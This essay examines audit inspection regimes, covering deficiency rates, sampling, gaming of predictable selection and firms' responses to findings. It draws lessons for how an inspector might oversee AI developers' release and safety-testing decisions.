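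The PCAOB cautions on its page of *U.S. Triennial Firms Inspection Data* that the audits it reviews aren't a representative sample and that results aren't necessarily comparable over time or among firms. Its staff nevertheless called the lower deficiency rates of 2024 a noticeable improvement and credited firms' training, supervision and in-person work. They may be right, but a falling rate alone can't establish that. The rate for the US Big Four then fell from 20 to 8 percent in a single year, and CLS Blue Sky Blog asks, among other things, whether the PCAOB had changed how it selected audits.

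### The international and British rates

IFIAR's *Survey of Inspection Findings 2025* (2026) covers only firms in the six largest international networks (BDO, Deloitte, EY, Grant Thornton, KPMG and PwC). Regulators inspected 836 audits of listed companies and had at least one finding in 292 of them, or 35 percent.

| Survey | Audits with a finding |
|---|---|
| 2014 | 47% |
| 2021 | 30% |
| 2022 | 26% |
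| 2023 | 32% |
| 2024 | 34% |
| 2025 | 35% |
| Target for 2027 | 24% |

IFIAR and the six networks agreed on the target, which meant cutting the 2023 rate by a quarter. The rate has risen instead, so the networks would now have to cut it by almost a third in two years.

The latest rise, from 34 to 35 percent, means little, because chance alone would often produce a difference of that size even if regulators had drawn both years' audits at random from an unchanged population. The rise from 26 percent in 2022 is too large to be due to chance, but it has several possible explanations. The mix of firms and audits inspected may have changed, since most of the regulators don't inspect every network's firm each year and they review different audits each time. A change in which regulators took part probably explains little of the recent rise, because 30 of them reported in each of the last three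 years and contributed 92 percent of the 2025 audits.

Another possibility is that inspectors are finding different kinds of fault. Faults in what auditors told the client's audit committee rose from 4 percent of the audits checked for them in 2024 to 11 percent in 2025, while faults in the audit report itself became less common. But faults in the auditing of estimates, which can conceal large errors, also rose, from 16 to 22 percent. The survey doesn't grade findings by severity, so an audit with one poor letter to the committee counts the same in the 35 percent figure as an audit with untested revenue.

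IFIAR (2026) released the survey with a caution that its members choose audits by risk and don't necessarily aim for a representative sample. IFIAR prefers to follow the three-year average, which rose from 30 to 33 percent. Averaging smooths out chance variation, but it doesn't correct for regulators who consistently pick risky audits.

The British figures appear better. The FRC inspected 116 audits for its 2026 review and judged that 79 percent were good or needed only limited improvements, the same share as the year before. The number needing significant improvements fell from ten to three.

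The overall share of satisfactory audits stayed at 79 percent, but it fell from 86 to 83 percent at the six largest firms and rose from 38 to 46 percent at the other firms. The inspectors reviewed only 13 audits at those other firms, so a different verdict on one audit would have changed their rate by almost 8 points. The FRC advises particular care with annual trends for this group, partly because it inspects different firms each year.

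The FRC also checked whether its choice of audits distorts the result. At the six largest firms, it added a sample of lower-risk audits that it wouldn't normally have chosen, and found no significant difference in quality. This is only weak evidence that no difference exists. If 25 of the 103 audits at these firms were lower-risk, for instance, the comparison could easily miss a true gap of 10 points.

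The FRC graded 79 percent of audits as satisfactory, but the remaining 21 percent cannot be compared directly with IFIAR's worldwide figure of 35 percent, because the two figures measure different things. The FRC grades each audit as a whole, and an audit that needs limited improvements still counts as satisfactory. IFIAR counts every audit with at least one significant departure from the standards, however good the rest of it was. The FRC's total also includes firms outside the six networks and covers a later period. The results would be comparable only if the two bodies' inspectors graded some of the same files without seeing each other's verdicts.

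### When auditors can guess the selection

An auditor who knows which file inspectors will open can prepare that file and neglect the others. Aobdia and Petacchi's *Do Audit Firms' Internal Inspection Programs Have Teeth?* found that partners at large audit firms could predict when internal reviewers would come and which of their engagements the reviewers would choose. Their teams concentrated effort on that engagement. After a good rating, they returned to their earlier level of effort, and after a bad one they worked harder for that client.

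If partners work harder on the audits they expect to be inspected, the deficiency rate that reviewers find will understate the rate across all their audits. For example, if the extra effort cuts the chance of a deficiency from 30 to 10 percent, reviewers will find a rate of 10 percent while the rate on the partners' other audits stays at 30 percent.

The benefit to investors of this extra effort is less certain. In that working paper, Aobdia and Petacchi found no change in the quality of clients' financial reports and suggested that the added hours might be inefficient. *The Effect of Audit Firm Internal Inspections on Auditor Effort*, the version they later published, reports some improvement in the year of the inspection. It also finds better financial reporting after a bad rating, provided the PCAOB hadn't judged the firm's internal inspection programme deficient. Predictable inspections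 may therefore improve the audits chosen for inspection, but they reveal little about other audits.

In a survey by Stefaniak and Houston (2009), 62 percent of audit partners could anticipate, or tried to anticipate, which engagements the PCAOB would inspect, almost the same share as for internal reviews. To be less predictable, inspectors sometimes choose an audit from an earlier year or examine routine areas that they rarely review. In each year from 2022 to 2024, they found a deficiency in 10 to 15 percent of the rarely reviewed areas they examined, mostly in items such as expenses and debt.

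Someone with enough data can still find a pattern in the PCAOB's selections. *Deciphering the PCAOB Inspection Process* (Aobdia, Li, Ramesh and Shen, *Management Science*) uses SEC records of which internet addresses opened which company filings to identify the PCAOB's addresses and track its searches from 2007 to 2016. For small audit firms, searches about their clients rose by 61 to 132 percent in the years when the PCAOB inspected the firm, which suggests that the searches reflect inspections. The researchers also had the names of 40 KPMG clients on the PCAOB's inspection list, from the trial that followed a leak of the list to the firm.

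Aobdia, Li and colleagues then built a model that predicts inspections of the Big Four's clients from public information alone. The study's *Internet Appendix* reports an AUC of 0.961 for the 2016 KPMG sample. This means that if one inspected client and one uninspected client were picked at random, the model would rate the inspected one as more likely to have been inspected about 96 percent of the time. The researchers fitted the model to this sample, so it would probably do worse on new data. Since inspectors review so few audits, even a good ranking would produce many false alarms.

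The survey figure doesn't show how often partners guess right, and the model may well do better. A partner has a handful of clients and probably relies on intuition, while the model ranks all of a firm's clients using variables that partners may never consider. But the PCAOB picks some audits at random, which neither partners nor a model can predict, and its other choices may also have become less predictable since 2016.

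The researchers mainly criticize the PCAOB for depending too much on conspicuous events, such as restatements, bankruptcies and changes of auditor, which already suggest a bad audit. A new finance chief attracts its attention, while a new chief executive hardly does. Shen calls the approach reactive. The audits that the model marks as inspected were also no more likely than others to precede a restatement, even though the PCAOB's selection method is meant to find the riskiest audits. Poor selection could explain this, but auditors who expected an inspection may also have worked harder and prevented some errors. In *Partner Rotation and PCAOB Inspections*, an experiment with auditors, participants put in more effort when the risk of inspection was high, which supports this possibility.

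Some predictability can be useful. According to Shen, the PCAOB inspects the auditors of very large companies such as Apple almost every year. Those auditors always have a reason to be careful, and a mistake in their audits would hurt the most investors. Predictability does more harm when auditors can safely assume that an audit will never be inspected.

### Sampling Developer A's decisions

Suppose the inspector reads 8 of Developer A's 40 files, chosen at random, leaving 32 unread. To find the chance of missing all 4 weak decisions, we can imagine placing those decisions one at a time among the 40 files.

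The first weak decision falls outside the sample with probability 32/40. If it does, 31 of the remaining 39 places are outside, so the next one also escapes with probability 31/39. The last two escape with probabilities 30/38 and 29/37. Multiplying gives the chance that all 4 escape:

(32 × 31 × 30 × 29) / (40 × 39 × 38 × 37) ≈ 0.39

The inspector therefore catches at least one weak decision about 61 percent of the time. For any number of decisions N, of which D are deficient, and a random sample of n, the general formula is

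P(at least one) = 1 − C(N − D, n) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of all possible samples that contain no deficient decision. With 16 files instead of 8, the probability rises to about 88 percent. To pass 95 percent, the inspector would have to read 21 files, more than half of the total.

These figures hold only if the inspector recognises every weak file. If the inspector overlooks one in five, the 61 percent falls to about 51 percent. The chance that a sample contains all 4 weak decisions is much lower, about 2 percent even for a sample of 16.

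Reading 8 files gives an even poorer estimate of the deficiency rate.

| Weak decisions in the sample of 8 | Rate the inspector would report | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 39% |
| 1 | 12.5% | 43% |
| 2 | 25% | 15% |
| 3 or 4 | 37.5% or 50% | 2% |

A sample of 8 can't produce the true rate of 10 percent. If Developer A had 4 weak decisions again the next year and the inspector drew a new sample of 8, the reported rate would change about 63 percent of the time. Newspapers might then describe an improvement or a decline that hadn't happened.

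### Which of a developer's decisions to inspect

Some weak decisions matter more than others. A random sample of 8 of the 40 decisions includes the cyberattack decision only one time in five. Suppose 4 of the 40 concern major releases, and the cyberattack decision is the only weak one among them. The inspector could read the files for all 4 major releases and use the remaining time for a random sample of the other 36.

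| Files read | Method | Chance of reading the cyberattack decision | Chance of reading at least one of the other 3 weak decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | All chosen at random | 20% | 50% |
| 8 | 4 major releases, 4 others at random | 100% | 31% |
| 16 | All chosen at random | 40% | 80% |
| 16 | 4 major releases, 12 others at random | 100% | 72% |

With 16 files, the inspector loses little by covering every major release, because 12 files remain for a random sample of the smaller decisions. With 8, only 4 remain, but that loss is probably worth accepting if a wrong decision about a major release could do much more harm than a wrong decision elsewhere. The inspector shouldn't pool the two groups into one deficiency rate, because major releases would then count for far more than their share of the decisions. Only the random sample can be used to estimate the deficiency rate among the smaller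 decisions, and even with 12 files that estimate would be very imprecise.

A developer that knows every major release will be inspected would have good reason to prepare those releases well, which is welcome if it means better tests. But it might also neglect its smaller decisions, or describe an important release as a minor update so that it isn't automatically inspected. The inspector would need a definition of "major" that the developer can't easily get around, based for instance on how much a model's capabilities have grown or how many more people can use it. The random sample could also catch some mislabelled releases.

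Unannounced selection helps with the smaller decisions, provided the developer finalizes each file before learning whether it has been selected. Audit firms used to have 45 days after releasing an audit report to finalize the file, and the PCAOB is cutting this to 14, partly to leave less time for improper changes. An AI developer could finalize its record on the day it makes the decision, then mark and date any later additions. The inspector could then announce the selection without giving anyone a chance to repair the evidence.

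An inspector could also carry out continuous review, following the developer's work throughout the year, much as the FRC's supervisors do with audit firms. The inspector could notice that staff had changed a filter or begun to use a model internally, and ask for the file while the decision was still reversible. But this takes experts' time all year, and the inspector learns mostly what the developer's staff choose to mention. Much of the FRC supervisors' work also stays private, so outsiders would find it hard to judge.

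Of these options, reading the file of every major release is the easiest for an inspector of AI developers to justify, because major releases are few and each can affect many people. Choosing between random checks and continuous review for the remaining time is harder. Unannounced random checks would give staff a reason to take care over every small decision, but would usually find a mistake only after the developer had acted on it. Continuous review could stop some mistakes in time, but the inspector would have to give up most of the random checks, which provide the only unbiased evidence about decisions nobody thought were risky.

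## How inspected firms respond

When an inspector reports the missing test in Developer A's cyberattack file, any improvement in safety depends on how Developer A responds. Audit firms have been responding to similar findings for more than twenty years, and their responses have varied.

### Four responses to a finding

Developer A could improve its work by running the missing test, finding out why staff skipped it and looking for the same gap in other decisions. Or it could do only what the inspector demands, adding this test but cutting others that no inspector has asked about. It could produce defensive documentation, written to fend off criticism, such as a long memo on why tests with the safeguards on were enough. It could also contest the finding as a difference of opinion between experts. A company may do several of these at once.

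| Response | Evidence that would reveal it |
|---|---|
| Real improvement | Fewer errors get through, including in work the inspector never examines |
| Effort up to the required level | Effort rises after a finding and falls after a clean inspection |
| Defensive documentation | Hours and files grow, but errors remain as common as before |
| Contesting | The firm disputes findings in writing. If it was wrong, the same faults return; if it was right, a reviewer who knows neither side's view agrees with it |

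A falling deficiency rate may mean that audits have improved, but it may also mean that auditors have learned which areas inspectors check or how to write more persuasive files. CLS Blue Sky Blog is sceptical of the Big Four's drop from 20 to 8 percent, partly because the trend from 2022 would have led to about 17 percent. The PCAOB published a staff study of the previous year's improvement but hadn't explained this larger one. Better evidence comes from things a firm can't easily tailor to inspections, such as errors in accounts whose audits nobody inspected.

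### Why the effect of inspections is hard to measure

The PCAOB can inspect every American firm that audits public companies, so researchers have no uninspected American firms to compare them with. Comparing audits before and after 2002 doesn't isolate the effect of inspections either, because the Sarbanes-Oxley Act changed much else at the same time and the Enron scandal had probably already made auditors more careful.

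Tracking the firms with the most findings overstates how much inspection improves them, because some were unlucky in which audits were inspected. Suppose 30 percent of a firm's audits are deficient and inspectors draw 20 at random. The chance that at least 45 percent of the sample is deficient is about one in nine. The firm's expected rate the next year is still 30 percent, so it would seem to have responded to criticism even if it had changed nothing.

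Researchers therefore look for a group of auditors that inspections didn't reach, and compare how the two groups changed:

effect = (change among inspected auditors) − (change among uninspected auditors)

If the share of clients receiving a warning rises from 10 to 14 percent among inspected auditors and from 10 to 11 percent among the others, the estimated effect of inspection is 3 percentage points. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes anything that affected both groups equally. It works only if the two groups would have changed in the same way without inspections. Nobody can observe that, so researchers usually check whether the groups followed similar trends before inspections began.

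### Countries that kept inspectors out

Foreign audit firms allow such a comparison. A firm in any country must register with the PCAOB if it audits a company listed in the United States, but some governments wouldn't let American inspectors in. According to an older article reproduced in InsuranceNewsNet's *PCAOB International Inspections*, 911 foreign firms were registered at the end of 2012, and legal conflicts and concerns about sovereignty blocked inspections in China and certain European countries.

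Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?*, compared auditors of foreign companies listed in the United States according to whether the PCAOB could inspect them. Auditors it could inspect more often warned that a client might not survive. They also reported more material weaknesses, which are gaps in a company's controls serious enough to let a material error through, and their clients manipulated their earnings less. Lamoreaux found no observable difference between the two groups before inspections began. The benefit appeared in countries with and without their own audit regulator.

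These results concern the threat of inspection as much as inspection itself, since an auditor may become more careful before inspectors visit. They have two weaknesses. Governments that refuse access may differ from those that allow it in ways that only start to matter later. Frightened auditors could also issue warnings too freely, so an increase in warnings doesn't necessarily mean the warnings are better.

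An earlier draft of a study by Nemit Shroff, *Real Effects of Financial Reporting Quality and Credibility* (2015), avoids the second weakness. It looks at companies outside the United States that weren't subject to American regulation but shared an auditor with a company that was. It compares them with similar companies in the same country whose auditors had no clients subject to American regulation. The PCAOB inspected the shared auditors, but selected only audits of their American-registered clients.

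Soon after PCAOB inspectors visited an audit firm, the quality of accounts improved, as measured by standard statistical models, at client companies whose audit files the inspectors weren't going to open. This is some of the best evidence for real improvement. The firms had no reason to polish those files for inspectors, so they had apparently changed how they worked in general.

Companies whose auditor was inspected didn't borrow or invest more until the inspection report became public, on average 863 days after the inspection. Long-term debt then grew from about 8 to 8.9 percent of assets, and annual investment from 4.6 to 5.1 percent. The final version of the paper, *Real Effects of PCAOB International Inspections* (Shroff 2019), reports that companies whose auditor received a public report without deficiencies raised additional outside capital worth 1.4 percent of their assets and increased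 investment by 0.5 percent of assets. These effects come more from publicity and lenders' trust than from better auditing.

### The law that opened China

China refused inspections for more than a decade, with little harm to Chinese companies and none to the Chinese government. Throughout that time, the companies could raise money from American investors even though no American inspector had read their auditors' files.

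Congress changed this with the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act of December 2020, which introduced the trading ban for companies whose auditors the PCAOB can't inspect. The ban originally applied after three years without access, but Congress cut that to two years in December 2022. The PCAOB signed an agreement with the Chinese authorities in August 2022, and its inspectors worked in Hong Kong that autumn. In December 2022 the Board announced that it had obtained complete access for the first time.

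The timing suggests that the threat worked where years of negotiation had failed. It targeted the auditors' clients, who had done nothing to block inspectors but had the most to lose and could press their own government to give way. It also depended on the size of the American market. If a smaller country had made the same threat, the companies might have left.

### The first inspections in the United States

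Researchers can still find a comparison in American data from the years when inspections were new. The PCAOB did limited inspections of the Big Four in 2003 and began full inspections of all the large firms in 2004. It then took three years to reach the small firms, so for a while some auditors had been inspected and others hadn't.

Gipper, Leuz and Maffett (2019), in *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility*, used this period to test whether investors came to trust company accounts more. If a company reports higher profits than analysts had forecast, its share price should rise, and it should rise further if investors believe the figure. The relationship can be written as

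price reaction = a + b × earnings surprise

where b, the earnings response coefficient, measures how strongly investors react to a given surprise. Gipper and colleagues measured the reaction over the three days around each announcement.

To measure the effect of inspecting large audit firms, Gipper, Leuz and Maffett compared American companies with foreign companies that were listed in the United States but whose foreign auditors were not covered by the first inspections. The 2015 version of their paper, *Public Audit Oversight and Reporting Credibility*, counts 4,289 companies in the first group and 579 in the second. After inspections began, the response of stock prices to unexpected earnings rose by almost 20 percent relative to the comparison group, mainly among profitable companies. For small audit firms, they compared companies whose auditors the PCAOB, the US audit regulator, had already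 inspected with companies whose auditors were still waiting, and again found an increase.

Two findings count against other explanations for the increase. It wasn't concentrated among Arthur Andersen's former clients, which had the most reason to reassure investors after Enron. It was also stronger among companies exempt from the new audits of internal control, so those audits can't explain it.

In the earlier version, Gipper and colleagues estimated that the average increase was equivalent to a fall of about 0.73 percentage points in companies' cost of equity capital, assuming that cost starts at 10 percent and earnings surprises are permanent. They add that this doesn't establish a net benefit. Investors' trust is also only indirect evidence about auditors, since investors can misjudge how much an audit has improved.

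Gipper was a research fellow at the PCAOB and Leuz an adviser, although the Board didn't fund their study.

### Warnings about internal control

*Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?* (DeFond and Lennox, 2015) tests whether auditors respond to what inspectors criticise, whereas the studies so far test whether inspections as a whole made a difference. An auditor who finds a material weakness in a company's internal control must issue an adverse opinion, which tells investors that the controls aren't effective. These opinions became much rarer between 2005 and 2010. The SEC suspected that auditors were missing weaknesses, and in 2010 the PCAOB told its inspectors to check whether auditors had enough evidence for their opinions on internal control.

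The table shows the Big Four's subsequent figures. The last column covers companies that probably should have received an adverse opinion, because their accounts later turned out to be wrong.

| Year | Inspected audits with an internal control deficiency | Adverse opinions, all clients | Adverse opinions, clients that misstated their accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | Not available | 10.0% | 19.9% |
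| 2010 | 3.8% | 1.9% | 3.8% |
| 2011 | 14.6% | 2.5% | 5.4% |
| 2012 | 23.4% | 2.8% | 6.1% |
| 2013 | 32.7% | 3.6% | 9.0% |

Criticism and adverse opinions rose together, but companies' controls might also have been getting worse. DeFond and Lennox therefore compared audit firms that had received more criticism with those that had received less. They used 13,933 opinions on internal control for the financial years 2010 to 2013, from 8 firms that the PCAOB inspected annually and 94 that it inspected every three years. For each opinion, they looked up the share of audits with internal control deficiencies in the firm's latest inspection report. Their statistical model accounts for lasting differences between firms, changes that affected all firms in the same year, and client characteristics such as size, losses and previous opinion.

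Firms that had received more criticism from inspectors went on to issue adverse opinions more often. At the 10th percentile of criticism, where inspectors had faulted 2.7 percent of the audits, the predicted probability of an adverse opinion was 2.0 percent. At the 90th percentile, where they had faulted 38.5 percent, it was 5.2 percent.

Deficiencies in other parts of the audit had no detectable effect on these opinions. The auditors therefore seem to have responded to the particular fault inspectors described, since a firm merely alarmed by a bad report might have become stricter about everything.

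DeFond and Lennox found no sign that the extra adverse opinions went disproportionately to companies with sound accounts, as they should have if auditors had issued them indiscriminately to be safe. Companies that were misstating their accounts became more likely to receive an adverse opinion after their auditor had been criticised, although the increase wasn't statistically significant for the smaller audit firms alone. For companies that never restated, nobody can tell whether an adverse opinion was deserved, because controls can be weak for years before they let an error through.

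Firms may also have issued more adverse opinions to try to make their next inspection easier, but this would not have helped them. Inspectors found inadequate testing of controls in 17 percent of inspected audits and inadequate evaluation of known weaknesses in only 2 percent, and in none of the sampled reports did they say that the auditor should have issued an adverse opinion. Firms that had issued more adverse opinions before an inspection also didn't get better results from it.

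Audit fees also rose after reports with more internal control deficiencies, which fits with auditors doing more work. The increase was statistically significant only at the firms inspected annually. Perhaps the clients of small firms weren't willing to pay for a more thorough audit.

Together, the tests are good evidence of real improvement in one kind of audit work. But DeFond and Lennox could only compare heavily criticised firms with lightly criticised ones, so they can't say how much inspections improved work at the lightly criticised firms. They also don't claim that the improvement was worth its cost.

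### After a finding and after a clean inspection

DeFond and Lennox had to work with rates for whole firms because the PCAOB doesn't publish the names of the clients whose audits it inspects. Aobdia had those names from confidential data the PCAOB gave him as a research fellow, so his paper *The Impact of the PCAOB Individual Engagement Inspection Process* follows individual audits before and after their inspection.

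Kellogg Insight's *Audit Regulations Meant to Curb Accounting Scandals Are Working, Mostly* (2018) reports that when an audit received a Part I finding, the team spent 9 percent more hours on the same client the following year, relative to audits that inspectors hadn't reviewed. Partners' hours rose by 20 percent. Two years later, the client had fewer restatements. The quality of the accounts improved most where the PCAOB had also criticised the firm's quality control system.

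The partners' hours are informative because partners are the most expensive people on the team, and a firm that only wanted more documentation could have left the writing to junior staff.

Auditors also put more hours into uninspected audits if another audit by the same office or partner had received a finding. So at least some firms treated the finding as a sign of a wider problem.

Clean inspections had the opposite effect. When inspectors reviewed an audit and made no Part I finding, the quality of the client's financial reporting fell the next year, and the auditors worked fewer hours the year after that. Aobdia suggests these teams relaxed because a second inspection had become less likely, or decided they had been doing more than necessary. Aobdia concludes that auditors and clients in several cases "gravitate toward the level set by the Part I Finding bar".

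Unlike other auditors, industry specialists didn't cut their hours or quality after a clean inspection, probably because their clients chose them for better work and would have noticed a decline.

Some of this pattern could be chance. A team that is short of time one year is more likely to get a finding, and its hours would tend to rise again the next year even without the finding. Chance is a weaker explanation for the extra hours on other audits and for the difference between specialists and everyone else.

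Inspectors found no problems in 72 percent of the audits they inspected. Aobdia still thinks the overall effect of inspections is positive, because the decline after clean results affected few engagements. The PCAOB inspected only about 50 of roughly 1,000 audits a year at each of the largest firms. This reasoning wouldn't apply to an inspector who reviewed most of a developer's important decisions, because any slackening after a clean result would affect most of the important work.

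### Fear, paperwork and morale

Figures on hours and restatements don't show why auditors changed their behaviour. Johnson, Keune and Winchel (2019), in *US Auditors' Perceptions of the PCAOB Inspection Process*, interviewed 20 experienced American auditors. They said that wanting a clean inspection report had greatly changed their procedures and quality control, but they had little trust in the PCAOB and questioned its expectations. Johnson and colleagues conclude that auditors comply because they fear enforcement, not because they agree with the inspectors about what makes a good audit.

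In an earlier version of the interview study, which DeFond and Lennox cite, auditors said that a bad inspection reduced their pay and their chances of promotion. Twelve of the 18 who were asked about the cost of correcting deficiencies said it was hard to pass on to clients, which gives firms good reason to make only the minimum corrections.

*PCAOB Inspections* (Westermann, Cohen and Trompeter, 2019) draws on 55 surveys and 20 interviews of auditors, collected between 2012 and 2017. Respondents compared inspectors to a prosecutor, judge and jury in one. They thought inspections had improved audits, but also described excessive documentation and a habit of ticking boxes instead of thinking, which Westermann and colleagues call "functionally stupid work practices". Some worried that auditors now focus so much on procedure that they know less accounting. Others said the stress was making it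 harder to attract and keep talented people.

The rules encourage some of this paperwork because, as DeFond and Lennox note, an auditor's word alone doesn't prove that an unrecorded test took place. Recording everything is safest for the individual auditor, even if most of the records never help anyone.

Aobdia and Petacchi suggest that when an audit firm's internal inspection programme is weak, much of the extra work teams do for it is probably excessive documentation. A poor inspector may therefore prompt as much extra work from a firm as a good one, but on the wrong things.

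Inspectors see the effects of their work more favourably than auditors do. *Insights into auditor public oversight boards* (Hanlon and Shroff, 2022) reports a survey of 170 inspectors at public regulators in 20 countries. Seventy-eight percent said that auditors frequently or very frequently adjust their general procedures, and 69 percent said the same about quality control systems. Inspectors have an interest in believing this, just as auditors have an interest in describing inspections as a burden. The two groups agree that auditors change what they do, and disagree mostly about whether the changes are useful.

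### Firms that dispute the findings

Audit firms often say that a finding reflects a difference in professional judgment. The PCAOB, quoted by DeFond and Lennox, says it has considered and rejected this argument for every published deficiency. Neither side is neutral. Aobdia's results count somewhat against the firms, because partners probably wouldn't spend 20 percent more time on a client over a disagreement they considered trivial. However, they might do so just to avoid another finding.

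Audit firms have practical reasons to contest inspection findings. A published finding may help someone sue the auditor. The University of Kansas' *Inspection reports expose audit firms to litigation, study finds* (2020) describes research on this risk by Nathan Lundstrom and his co-authors. A firm may also worry about how accepting criticism in writing would look in court.

How a firm disputes findings may help predict its later behavior. *A multi-method analysis of the PCAOB's relationship with the audit profession* examines the response letters that large audit firms wrote in the early years of inspection. Firms that wrote more negative letters were more likely to have later findings that led a client to restate its accounts. They were also more likely to leave criticisms of their quality control uncorrected for so long that the PCAOB published them.

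This may be because firms that resent a finding put less effort into correcting it, or because firms with deeper problems received harsher reports and wrote angrier letters. In either case, a hostile reply would be a reason for the inspector to return sooner, but not to assume that the firm is wrong. If inspectors punished objections, firms would soon stop raising justified ones.

### What inspections cost, and studies that found little benefit

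In the published version of *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?* (2017), DeFond and Lennox write that academic studies had generally found little evidence that inspections improve American audits. They also cite research showing that clients rarely left an auditor after a bad inspection report.

Some of these disappointing results may come from weak tests. Gramling and colleagues, for example, tested whether small firms issued more warnings about clients' survival after inspectors criticised their work on such warnings, and found no significant link. But DeFond and Lennox counted only 5 such criticisms among the 650 audits that inspectors reviewed at those firms, too few to detect much of an effect.

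The evidence on fees is also mixed. *PCAOB inspection deficiencies and audit fees* (Alam, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) summarises earlier studies. One found no change in the Big Four's fees after inspection reports. Aobdia found that hours rose after a finding but fees didn't, which would mean that the firm bore the cost. Small firms with criticised quality control charged more only if they had corrected the problem. Fees are a poor measure of improvement anyway, because a client may pay for useless documents as well as useful tests.

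The public costs are easier to establish. *Literature Review of the PCAOB* (Lillywhite, Lyu and Zamani, 2017) reports that the Board's annual operating expenses grew from $29 million in 2003 to $250 million in 2015, and its staff from 118 to 851. Spending on registration and inspection was about $153,000 for each audit reviewed in 2015, up from $95,000 in 2010. These figures don't include what the audit firms spent on preparing for inspections and answering findings.

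Regulation also drove firms away, which shrank the market. According to Lillywhite and colleagues, 618 small audit firms stopped auditing American public companies between the passage of the Act and the end of 2008. This may have helped if the worst auditors left, but studies disagree about whether they did.

Together, the studies suggest that inspections made auditors work harder, and that the work improved at least where inspectors had identified a specific fault. Nobody has shown that the benefits exceeded the costs, or that most of the extra effort was worthwhile.

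### Responses to expect from a developer in a race

An AI developer competing to release the best model has a stronger reason than an audit firm to do the minimum, because careful work can delay a launch. Liu and Matsuno describe an auditor's choice in a way that also fits a developer. Greater effort is costly, but it makes a finding less likely. A finding hurts at once, and it hurts again later because the inspector will watch the firm more closely. In a simplified version of their model, careful work pays if

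C < q × d × (F + L)

C is the cost of the careful work, d is how much the work reduces the probability of a deficiency, and q is the probability that an inspector will read the file and report the deficiency. F is the immediate cost of a finding, and L is the later cost of closer scrutiny.

Suppose that testing Developer A's model with the safeguards off would delay its release by two weeks and cost $20 million in sales. The test would reduce the probability of a deficient file from 60 to 10 percent, so d is 0.5. If the inspector reads the file for every major release and recognises 80 percent of deficiencies, q is 0.8. Developer A then gains from running the test only if a finding would cost it more than $20 million / (0.8 × 0.5) = $50 million. If the inspector read only one file in five, q would be 0.16 and a finding would have to cost more than $250 million.

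The figures are invented, and developers have other reasons to test their models, including lawsuits, their reputation and the many employees who care about safety. But the formula helps explain why an inspector who only publishes criticism may have little effect on a company in a hurry. It also suggests that inspectors should cover all the leading developers at once, because a two-week delay hurts a developer much less if its competitors have to run the same test.

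Defensive documentation would be a worse problem at AI developers than at audit firms. An audit firm has to pay people to write its files, whereas an AI developer can have a model produce hundreds of pages of justification in minutes. Inspectors could therefore tell almost nothing about the effort behind a file from its length. They would need evidence that is harder to fake, such as how much computing power and specialists' time the company used for the tests, and whether a result ever led it to delay or change a release.

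AI developers would contest findings more often than audit firms do, and they would be right more often. Audit firms and their inspectors argue about the same written standards, which AI developers and their inspectors may not have, and a developer usually knows its own model better than an inspector does. Inspectors could give disputed findings to a second team that hasn't seen the first team's conclusion.

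A few developers may behave like the specialist auditors and stay above the minimum after a clean inspection. This would require customers who value safety and can recognise it. A hospital or bank might ask for evidence of safety before it buys, but most people who use a chatbot have no way to compare developers' safety.

If every developer comes under inspection on the same day, researchers studying which of these responses inspections produce could run into the same problem as in auditing. Introducing inspections one company at a time would help little, because there are only about half a dozen companies. An inspector could instead announce in advance that it will closely review a randomly chosen half of the smaller decisions, and later compare errors in both halves. This comparison would understate the benefit if staff carried better habits over from the reviewed half to the other.

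### Follow-up, credit and refused access

An inspector first has to choose what to reinspect. Returning to the decisions and teams with findings gives a developer a reason to avoid findings and lets the inspector check that it fixed the fault. The published finding doesn't show whether the fault remains, since a deficiency in Part I.A doesn't necessarily mean that the firm hasn't addressed it, according to the PCAOB's *inspection procedures*. But Aobdia's evidence suggests that standards would slip if a clean result brought a long break from inspection. An inspector could follow up every serious finding within months and keep the chance of a random check just as high for teams that had done well. If the inspector had a small staff, this would leave fewer people for first-time inspections.

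Rewarding work beyond the minimum is harder. If every acceptable file gets the same result, a developer that spends money and time on additional tests gets no credit for them. A higher grade could partly compensate the developer, especially if customers or insurers paid attention to it. The grade would have to be based on tests that the inspector had repeated or that had changed a decision, because otherwise developers would earn it with paperwork. Inspectors would be tempted to turn the best practice they see into next year's requirement, which would raise standards but discourage developers from showing them anything new.

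The penalty for refusing access has to be worse than the consequences of a bad finding, or a developer with something to hide will refuse. A fine may be enough for small refusals, such as withholding a document. For a complete refusal, the Chinese case suggests threatening to bar the developer from the market, but the American law allows two years of refusal first, and a frontier model may be obsolete by then. An AI inspector would need to act within weeks, for instance by treating a decision it can't examine as unsupported and stopping the release. A developer could respond by keeping its model out of that country, and a government whose hospitals and companies already depended on the model might decide that carrying out the threat would do too much harm.

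## Publishing deficiencies or keeping them confidential

Publishing a finding can hurt a developer more than keeping it confidential, because customers, insurers and competitors can react to it. But staff who expect their words to be published may tell the next inspector less. US law addresses this conflict for audit firms by making some findings public immediately and keeping others private if the firm fixes the problems within a year.

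### The American compromise

When the Board publishes a deficiency in an engagement, it names the audit firm but not the client. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act forbids the Board from publishing criticisms of a firm's quality control if the firm addresses them "to the satisfaction of the Board" within 12 months (quoted in Lennox and Pittman, 2010, *Auditing the auditors*).

The Board can still share the confidential portion with other American regulators and law enforcement agencies that agree to protect it, according to IAS Plus' *Information for audit committees about the PCAOB inspection process*.

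Leaving out the client's name protects a company that may have done nothing wrong. The deficiency is the auditor's, and the accounts seem to be sound in most deficient audits, but naming the company could still cause its share price to fall.

The case for delaying criticisms of quality control rests on candour and on repair. To learn that a firm's technical experts can't overrule a partner, an inspector needs people at the firm to explain how it really makes decisions, and they will be more guarded if the explanation may end up in a lawsuit. The delay also gives the firm something to gain from a quick repair. In simplified form, a repair pays if

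R < b × V

A firm gains financially from a repair if R < bV, where R is the cost of the repair, b is how much it reduces the probability of publication, and V is what publication would cost the firm. For example, a $4 million repair that cuts the probability of publication from 90 to 10 percent is worthwhile if publication would cost the firm more than $5 million. Immediate publication would remove this particular incentive, since the firm would suffer the loss whether or not it made the repair.

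The incentive can fail if clients and investors ignore published criticisms, because V is then close to zero. It can also fail if a new $200,000 manual satisfies the Board as often as a real repair does, because the firm will then buy the manual instead of making the repair.

### What investors don't learn

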